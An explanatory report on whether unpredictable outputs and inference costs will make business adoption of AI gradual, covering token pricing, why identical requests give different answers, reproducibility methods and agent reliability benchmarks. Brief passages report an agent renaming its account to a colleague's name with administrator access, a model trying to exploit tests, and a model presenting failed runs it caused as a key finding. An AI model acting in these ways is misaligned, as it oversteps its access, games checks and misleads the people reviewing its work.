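# Will unpredictable AI outputs and inference costs make business adoption of AI gradual?

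## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to hold?

Investors, executives and researchers disagree about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change businesses. Some expect the change to be slow because AI systems do not give the same answer every time and because each use costs money. Others expect AI to transform most firms within a few years.

The dispute is mostly about language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer trains one on an enormous amount of text until it becomes good at predicting how a text continues. The model reads and writes in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. To answer a question, it takes in the question's tokens, computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference.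 Business customers commonly pay by the token. Cruftbox's *The WWI Biplane Era of Enterprise AI*, a practitioner's blog post, compares this to counting the words in an email and charging for them.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. A chatbot asked about a disputed invoice will explain what to look for, while an agent can open the invoice, find the order in the database, compare the two and draft the complaint. Each step takes another round of inference, so an agent usually uses far more tokens than a chat does. Firms hope to use agents in workflows, which are repeated business processes with defined steps, such as handling a claim or closing the monthly accounts.

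Most of those workflows already run on ordinary software. Unlike an AI model, a payroll program applies fixed rules, so the same hours and tax code produce the same payslip every time, and each extra run costs almost nothing. A bug normally produces the same wrong figure on every run, so someone can find and fix it. TechInformed, a technology news site, argues that payroll, payments and tax calculation need this kind of consistency, which auditors can check, and don't need a system that works by probabilities.

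A language model offers neither the consistent output nor the near-zero cost. The same request submitted twice will often produce different wording, and occasionally different substance, which engineers call non-determinism. Each use costs little, but the total grows with volume. In a worked example on a personal blog, *AI Adoption vs AI Reality*, a model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and summarising one document costs about 2.4 cents. At 10,000 documents a day, the bill is $240 a day, or about $87,000 a year.

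### The exchange of February 2026

Neither complaint was new in 2026. *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise* (Shoham, 2025) had blamed the high cost of errors for holding back AI in companies, but predicted that mass deployment would come next. Shoham is a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company AI21 Labs. On costs, work from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, had criticised economists for asking whether AI can do a task but ignoring whether it would pay. It expected AI's displacement of labour to be "more gradual than abrupt", but cautioned that the economics of language models were not yet well understood.

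In All-In Podcast's *Debt Spiral or NEW Golden Age?* (2026), an episode of 13 February that listed "token budgets surpass salaries" among its topics, the investors Jason Calacanis and Chamath Palihapitiya discussed what AI agents cost them. Fore (2026), in *Mark Cuban says AI won't take your job anytime soon*, reported the figure as more than $300 a day in some cases. Palihapitiya warned, "I'll run out of money," and was rethinking how much to let top developers spend. *15 February 2026* (2026), an issue of a technology newsletter, described a viral post about accelerating AI and reported that investors were selling one sector after another that week for fear that AI would hit it next.

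At $300 a day, an agent costs $109,500 over 365 days, which is where the headlines about a $100,000 agent came from, and $75,000 over 250 working days. The lower figure is probably closer if the agent works only when a developer does, and the higher one if it runs unattended through weekends. Either way, this is heavy use by software developers. The blog post with the 2.4-cent summaries puts moderate use at a mid-sized company at $20 to $40 per employee per month. Even the lower annual figure comes to $6,250 a month, at least 150 times as much. The $300 figure is also an odd reason to expect slow adoption, since nobody runs up such a bill without using agents a great deal.

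Mark Cuban, the entrepreneur and former star of *Shark Tank*, responded to the clip on X. He called the cost the "smartest counter" so far to predictions that AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, and added the complaint about consistency. He said agents space out, fail to recognise their mistakes and resemble college interns who turn up hungover. He also said they lack a sense of consequences. In his example, an agent can predict that a cup pushed off a high chair will fall but not what happens next, which an 18-month-old learns quickly from the parents' faces.

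In another post on X in 2026, Cuban argued that the biggest challenge for AI in business is that nobody can yet guarantee "the same answer to the same question, every time". The post, reproduced in QRA Corp's *Experts are AI's Complements. Not its Bouncers*, concludes that people who know a field well enough to challenge an AI's output are becoming more valuable. Jordan Kyriakidis, QRA Corp's chief executive, agrees about the value of experts but objects to the reason. If experts matter because models are unreliable, he argues, they will matter less as models improve. The same objection applies to any forecast of slow adoption that rests on today's error rates.

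Cuban is an odd person to cite for slow adoption. His February posts were about whether AI will replace workers, and a firm can use AI in every department without dismissing anyone. He has said all year that firms should adopt it. *Mark Cuban Says AI Is ‘Stupid’* (Small, 2026) quotes him in January as saying that AI is stupid and that companies that are not great at it will fail. In a conference interview on 31 March, he predicted that within three years every company will either have become very good at AI or have closed (Dallas Innovates, 2026). *Billionaire Mark Cuban warns workers who push back on AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reported in December that he was telling young employees that the hesitant will be stuck at the office while colleagues who use AI go home.

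Cuban supplies the best-known evidence for the argument but rejects its conclusion. It is consistent to believe both that AI is too erratic and expensive to replace most workers and that it will determine which firms survive. But if firms that are slow to adopt AI are out of business by 2029, the surviving firms will have adopted it quickly.

Those who expect rapid change think the obstacles will not last, or that competition will force firms to adopt AI despite them. Fore reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks AI could become capable of most jobs in "much less than five years". Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, argues against rationing tokens, because a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but cannot recover from being left behind.

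### Four premises

The argument for gradual adoption needs more than the observation that models are inconsistent and cost money. It depends on four claims, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. AI outputs vary in ways that matter to the business process.
2. Containing that variation is expensive.
3. Inference costs are rising.
4. Unreliability and cost, and not other things, set the pace of adoption.

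The argument requires that variation in a model's outputs matters to the business, which will be true for some processes and false for others. It matters if a model gives two different figures for the same tax bill, because they cannot both be right, but not if it words the same summary in two equally useful ways. Firms need reliability, meaning consistently correct behaviour over repeated runs and changing conditions. Getting the same answer every time is not enough, because a model could give everybody the same wrong answer. The relevant comparison is with people, whose work also varies. Companies hire interns, for example, and have somebody else check their work.

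**The cost of checking outputs.** Unpredictable outputs add to costs when businesses have to check them. The Cruftbox blogger, unwilling to trust a single model, built an app in which three models debate a question until they agree. This may well improve the answers, but it means paying for at least three responses instead of one. Having a person check outputs before they take effect costs wages instead. Unpredictable outputs can also make bills unpredictable, because an agent that takes a wrong turn uses extra tokens to recover. Hale (2026), in *Could AI agents be causing surprise bills at your business?*, reported in October that companies were struggling with AI costs they could not predict.

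Some processes, though, are easy to check. Cuban's example in Dallas was Rebel Cheese, a vegan cheese company in which he has invested. Its agent photographs each parcel before shipping, works out the size, looks up the correct price and compares that with the carrier's invoice. When the two differ, it files a request for credit. Cuban said this saves $50,000 a month with no human involvement, though his stake in the company is a reason for some caution about the figure. A model could be fairly erratic and still be worth using here. A mistaken request probably does little harm, since the carrier can refuse it, and even at $300 a day the agent would cost only about $9,000 a month.

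**Rising costs.** "Cost" can mean the price of a token, the cost per task (the price of all the tokens one piece of work consumes, including retries) or a firm's total bill, and these can move in opposite directions. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, says longer prompts and deeper reasoning drive up usage costs, and both can outweigh price cuts like those of 2026. *Welcome to February 18, 2026* (2026), from the newsletter The Innermost Loop, describes vendors moving from a fixed fee per user to charges for tokens consumed or tasks completed, which makes the cost of each use visible to the customer. Cuban, however, predicted in Dallas that processing would become faster and cheaper sooner than people think.

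The argument could hold even if inference does not become more expensive, as long as it costs more than the work is worth. But if costs are high and falling, firms would probably hold back for a while and then adopt quickly as more tasks become worth automating. A rising total bill is also weak evidence that costs are slowing adoption, because rapid adoption raises the bill too.

The claim that unpredictable outputs and inference costs set the pace of adoption is the hardest to test, because slow adoption has other possible causes. Cuban offers one in the Dallas interview, which suggests that large companies get poor returns from AI because they add it to their existing way of working instead of rebuilding the business around it. Dallas Innovates' *The Last Word* reports that Cuban called this the "hardest challenge" for chief executives, who must decide whether to dismantle a working company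 knowing that its share price could collapse in the meantime. Companies would still face this problem even if AI models were perfectly consistent and cost nothing to run.

The causes of slow adoption are also hard to separate. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) discusses a finding that business leaders name employees' unwillingness to adopt new tools as the top barrier to AI pilots. The article interprets this as employees declining to use tools that don't work dependably, which would make unreliability the underlying cause. A survey that asks managers for the main obstacle can't show whether employees are resisting unreliable tools or new tools in general.

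A better test is where adoption happens first. If unreliability and cost slow adoption, AI should spread fastest where mistakes are easy to catch and tokens are cheap relative to the work. Forrester describes roughly this pattern, with companies starting on low-risk, high-volume jobs such as summaries, translation and first drafts, and moving more slowly where errors at scale would do more harm. That fits the argument, though cautious managers might introduce any new technology in the same order.

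### What would count as gradual

People can call almost any change gradual after the fact, so the word needs a definition that events could contradict. It could describe at least three things. The adoption rate is the share of firms that use AI at all, so a company with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a company whose AI agents settle most of its claims. Depth of use is how many of a firm's functions and tasks use AI, and how much of the work AI does without supervision. The effect on output is how much AI changes what a firm, or the economy, produces per hour worked.

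A firm can use more AI without getting more done. Burleigh cites a study by ActivTrak, a maker of workplace-monitoring software, that followed 10,584 users for 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Their time on email rose by 104%, and they did not save time in any category of activity. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused these changes, and time spent on an activity does not measure output.

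A reasonable deadline is early 2029, three years after the podcast. Cuban uses that horizon, and it falls within the few years in which others expect AI to transform firms. The thresholds below are a matter of judgement.

| Measure | Gradual, if by early 2029 | Rapid, if by early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Most firms still do not use AI | Most firms use AI |
| Depth of use | Most firms that use AI confine it to a few functions, or have a person approve each output | Most firms that use AI let it complete core workflows in several functions without a person approving each output |
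| Effect on output | Growth in output per hour stays within a percentage point of its earlier average | Growth in output per hour runs at least a percentage point a year above its earlier average, and stays there |

Depth of use should count most, because the argument is about business processes. People who believe adoption will be gradual would expect a high adoption rate with shallow use, and output may lag behind both. If depth reaches the right-hand column by early 2029, the prediction of gradual adoption is wrong, even if the productivity figures have not changed yet. It would also be wrong if little happened for several years and most firms then handed their core workflows to AI within one or two years.

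## Why does an AI system give different answers to the same request?

Some of the variation is deliberate, and a developer can switch that part off with one setting. This usually doesn't remove all the variation. Identical requests still produce different answers now and then because of how computers round numbers and how providers share their machines among customers.

### Sampling

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

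$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score, *p* is its probability and *T* is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by *T* doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities, so at temperature 1 it picks the less likely token about 27% of the time. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

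A computer makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed, so the draw is not strictly random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, points out that sampling with a fixed seed gives the same output every time if the model, the text it reads and the numerical calculations also stay the same. Sampling is therefore easy to control, but the calculations are harder to keep the same.

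### Rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions can change a total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds it to 1,230. If it adds another 4, the total is still 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models, has a precision of between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as 1.0. It also shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives different totals in BF16 but the same total in FP32, a 32-bit format.

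These errors usually don't change the output, because the most likely token is usually well ahead. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model answered the same question twice at temperature 0, and at one point the next word could be "know" or "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other, so the first run produced "know" and the second "have". Since a model chooses each token based on the text before it, the two runs were then continuing different texts.

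In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, first one at a time and then again at six per second. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

### Other customers' requests

A machine that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so something must be changing the order. Many engineers attributed this to the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs most AI models. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, and they assumed that it added the results in whatever order the calculations finished.

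*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the differences mainly to changes in how many requests are processed together. A GPU can repeat one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time. But providers process several customers' requests in a batch, because a GPU working on a single request leaves much of its capacity idle. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is, and the software picks the fastest way to divide up the sums for that size, so the same request can be calculated differently at different times.

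*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request arrives alone, the GPU splits the work between two of its processors. One computes *a* + *b*, the other computes *c* + *d*, and the GPU then adds the two results. If four requests arrive together, each processor has enough work to take whole requests, and it adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right. The numbers are the same, but adding them in a different order can change the rounding.

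The effect looks random to a customer, who cannot see how busy the server is, but no other customer's text leaks into the answer. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

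### How much the answers change

The differences between the Feynman answers would not matter to a business. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how often the substance changes too. They gave 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-30B, a smaller Alibaba model, at temperature 0 and under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% throughout, so the answers that improved nearly offset those that got worse. This is reassuring for a business that cares about average accuracy, but a changed answer could still affect an individual customer.

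In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured how much token probabilities vary between repeated runs. They ran four models on four kinds of chip from Nvidia and Huawei, in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 requests, repeating each configuration 50 times and tracking the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across chips and models. Nearly all of it affected tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

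Softmax explains that pattern. With two tokens at temperature 1, their probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are tied, an error that widens the gap by 0.1 raises the first token's probability from 50% to 52.5%. If the first token is already ahead by 5, the same error raises it from 99.33% to 99.39%. Rounding is therefore fairly unlikely to change a short answer with few near-ties, but it has many more chances to change a long one.

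Yuan and colleagues' main experiment supports this. They ran four small models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long working before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with zero in FP32. The BF16 figure is high partly because the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

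The effect on length is arguably more of a problem for a business. On the competition problems, the length of the reasoning model's answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B, which does not write long working. At the price used in the earlier document-summary example, $15 per million tokens written, 9,200 tokens cost 14 cents, nearly six times as much as one summary. A rounding error can therefore noticeably change the bill even when the answer is the same.

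### Changes that only look random

Sometimes the answer changes because the provider has changed the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that a provider can release a new version of a model under the old name without telling customers. OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help customers track such changes.

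An AI agent's answers can also vary because the information it looks up changes. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. Its next step depends on the conversation so far, the refund policy it retrieves, the customer's account history and the state of the order database. Given the same message, it may ask a question in one run and pass the case to a person in another. If the company changed its refund policy between runs, a different answer may well be the correct one. Fixing the random seed does not keep the retrieved information the same, so to repeat a run exactly, the company would also have to save everything the agent read and supply the saved copies.

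Customers also phrase the same question differently. "Can I return this?" and "Is it too late to send this back?" may call for the same reply, but they are different strings of tokens, so they produce different scores from the start. Joshi and colleagues found that models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard wording often failed when they rephrased or reordered the prompt. More precise arithmetic cannot fix this, because the input is different.

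### What identical outputs cost

To address the batching problem, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote some of the kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

In the original post's test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the normal software and 42 seconds with the better of two repeatable versions. That is 61.5% more time, or 38% less throughput, the amount of work a server completes per second. The post gives no percentage, but later accounts often cite 61.5%, which *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) wrongly describes as a loss of throughput. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published later the same month as the post,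 reported an average slowdown of 34%, or about 26% less throughput, for repeatable outputs in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang also lets users set a seed for each request, so outputs can be repeatable above temperature 0. LMSYS still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

How much repeatable answers slow a server depends heavily on the workload. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues found that a single customer who needs repeatable answers can slow down everybody else. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to put all 11 through the slower kernels, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415.

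Their own method, LLM-42, applies the expensive treatment only where somebody wants it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It runs those tokens through the same model again in a batch of fixed size, so the sums always have the same order. This is relatively cheap, because a model can check many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one.
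3. It releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, replaces the token at that point with the one from the check, and discards the rest.
4. It resumes from there.

Requests that do not need repeatable answers skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, the server kept up 911 tokens per second.

By November 2026 the slowdown from making answers repeatable was smaller still. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and stops batch size from affecting which one the software uses. Once tuned for the expected traffic, it took 4% to 17% longer per token than normal. The built-in repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal. If prices rose in proportion to the time, a 17% increase would add less than $15,000 to the $87,000 annual bill for summarising 10,000 documents a day. An increase of that size is unlikely to decide whether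 a firm automates the work.

Repeatability holds only for a particular model on particular hardware and software, so an upgrade can change the answers. The built-in modes meant to ensure it do not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested those of vLLM and SGLang and found mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, though three of the four configurations had none on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests compared every bit of the token scores, and many such mismatches would never change a word. A bigger obstacle for most firms is that they rent models over the internet, and only the provider can control how it batches their requests.

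### Repeatable is not the same as correct

If the model and machines stay fixed, engineers can now more or less offer the guarantee that Mark Cuban found missing, that the same request will get the same answer. Qin and colleagues, who proved mathematically that their own system gives repeatable outputs, state that such a system can still produce wrong ones.

A model that always gives the same answer to the same request can still give different answers to similar requests. Two customers might send the same complaint, except that one begins with "Hello". If granting and refusing the refund have nearly equal scores, the greeting could change the decision, and the model would make the same unfair distinction every time.

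Joshi and colleagues argue that identical outputs are the wrong goal. Always taking the likeliest token tends to produce repetitive text. On maths problems, sampling several solutions and choosing the most common answer improves accuracy. Testers who run each prompt once at temperature 0 will miss a dangerous response that appears only occasionally. These are good reasons to sample, but weaker reasons to give up repeatability, because a fixed random seed allows both. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 and then reproduced every one exactly. Most businesses need what Joshi and colleagues call semantic stability, where the meaning or outcome stays the same even if the wording varies.

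Exact repeatability is most useful for debugging, because an engineer who can reproduce a failure can look for its cause and check whether a change has fixed it. Repeatability also helps auditors, who can rerun a decision to confirm that a particular model produced it from particular data. A log of inputs and outputs cannot prove that, but it is probably enough for an auditor who only wants to know what the firm decided and on what information.

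Repeatability helps a business treat customers equally only when their inputs are identical. If a lender reduces every application to the same set of fields, two applicants with identical entries will get the same decision no matter how busy the server is. Repeatability does not help applicants who describe the same circumstances in different words, and it does not remove a bias that the model applies consistently.

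A firm that mainly needs correct payouts or tax bills gains little from repeatable output. On Xin and colleagues' maths problems, Qwen3-30B gave the same text at every level of load in SGLang's repeatable mode, but it was no more accurate. It scored 93.6%, against 93.7% to 94.0% in the normal mode.

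## How reliable are AI agents when a task must succeed every time?

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right can still fail most of the jobs a business gives it, because a job usually takes many steps. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones, and a firm can plan around failures only if they are consistent.

Suppose an agent settles an insurance claim in *n* steps and gets each step right with probability *p*. If a single error ruins the claim and errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

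$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it settles 36% of 20-step claims correctly. That share rises to 82% at 99% per step and to 98% at 99.9%. By the same formula, an agent that must finish nine jobs out of ten can handle jobs of about 10 steps at 99% per step, or about 105 steps at 99.9%.

Real agents depart from this formula in two ways. First, they can notice and fix errors. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four out of five of its mistakes has an effective rate of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 99%, which raises its success over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. Second, errors tend to cluster. If an agent handles 95% of claims perfectly and gets every step wrong on the rest, perhaps because they are handwritten, its accuracy per step is still 95%, and it also settles 95% of claims correctly.

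When failures cluster, a second agent is less likely to catch the first one's mistakes. If two agents each miss 5% of errors independently, only 0.25% get past both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so the real figure may be much closer to 5%.

### Errors that nobody repairs

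To study what happens when repair fails, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The error behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed it.

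One example comes from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and waited for Alex to reply. One bad step near the start had made all the later ones useless, and the agent was still waiting 81 turns later, when the run ended.

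These figures don't measure how often agents repair their errors, because the sample leaves out runs in which an agent repaired its error and went on to succeed. Some of the failures also weren't really caused by the model. In 26 of 58 runs of one older system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A customer would still get a wrong answer, but an engineer can fix a bug like that.

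### The same task eight times

Many businesses care more about repeated tasks than long ones. An agent that handles refunds, for example, may get the same request thousands of times. The usual measure of this kind of reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. It differs from pass@k, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts, which can be high even for an inconsistent agent.

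For a single task, pass^k is *p* to the power *k*. For a set of tasks it is the average of those figures, so it depends on how the failures are spread. Each agent in this table has an average accuracy of 90%:

| How the agent reaches 90% | Succeeds on all eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% |

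For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the agent has the same success rate on every task. Raising one task's rate from 90% to 100% increases its chance of eight straight successes by 57 percentage points, while lowering another's from 90% to 80% reduces its chance by only 26. The agent in the bottom row is by far the easiest to use, because the firm can find out which tasks always fail and give them to somebody else.

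AI agents seem to be consistent on some tasks and unpredictable on others. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has agents attempt each of its software tasks six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have passed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Six successes don't establish that an agent will succeed every time, though, because an agent with a true success rate of 95% passes all six attempts about 74% of the time.

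### Accuracy has improved faster than reliability

Anthropic asked more than 80,000 people about AI, and the concern they raised most often was unreliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite that survey and try to measure reliability separately from accuracy. The team, at Princeton University, took four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics:

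| Dimension | Metrics | How the team tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, reworded prompts | Injected faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, wrote five paraphrases of each task |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task |
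| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of harm | Had a language model look for violations |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The Brier score combines the two.

The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two settings and GPT-5.5), Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) and Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7). Each model attempted two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require browsing and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy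 was considerably higher on the 26 clean tasks, so errors in the benchmark had caused some of the agents' apparent failures.

Over those two years, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time, and the number of tokens they used on it varied widely. Most handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which makes it hard for a firm to decide which answers to check. The newest models broke far fewer rules, although the most common violation was still an incorrect charge or refund.

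The consistency result needs some care because of how the score works. For each task, the team calculated

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that fails all five times also scores 1.

The team's consistency score does not depend on accuracy, as intended, but it can fall when an agent improves. If an agent goes from always failing a task to completing it 80% of the time, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, while its chance of five successes in a row rises from zero to 33%. A firm would much rather have the improved agent. This arithmetic may account for some of the flat trend. It may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the paper attributes to larger models having more ways to solve a problem.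 The results on rewording and confidence use other formulas, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between agents that assist a person and agents that act alone. Coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer approves the output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a good assistant and still be unfit to issue refunds by itself. All three developers have since released newer models, so the study covers agents only up to mid-2026.

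### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's main measure for AI agents is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which tracks the length of task they can complete. Testers time human experts on each task, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. When an agent with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person.

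The length of task an AI agent can complete depends heavily on the required success rate. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user cites METR's figures for GPT-5, measured by how long the tasks take a person, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025). By November 2026, the 50% figure had risen to about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

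Businesses often need agents to succeed at least 99% of the time, and METR does not publish a time horizon at that level. An agent must complete about 300 tasks without failure for a tester to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. The tasks would also have to be very short, and one broken task could distort the result.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate the missing figure. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. This is *p* to the power *n* again, with minutes in place of steps. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

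Ord's half-life model does not fit GPT-5 very well. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. An agent that always fails certain short tasks and always completes certain long ones would produce this kind of gap, because its success would depend on the task itself rather than its length. Extending METR's own curve for GPT-5 gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, compared with two minutes under Ord's model. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, the same two methods put its 99% horizon between 9 and 35 minutes. These are extrapolations well beyond the data, but they show how an agent can finish half of week-long tasks and still be dependable only on short ones.

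The individual horizons are uncertain, though their trend is better established. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had measured human times for only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting the tests.

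### Work that is harder to check

Unlike most office work, METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds longer and more open-ended tasks for the November update, including some that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

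*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on jobs at the research group Epoch AI and marked their work by the standards applied to employees. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye count this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. This mistake would worry a manager more than a crash, because the report looks finished.

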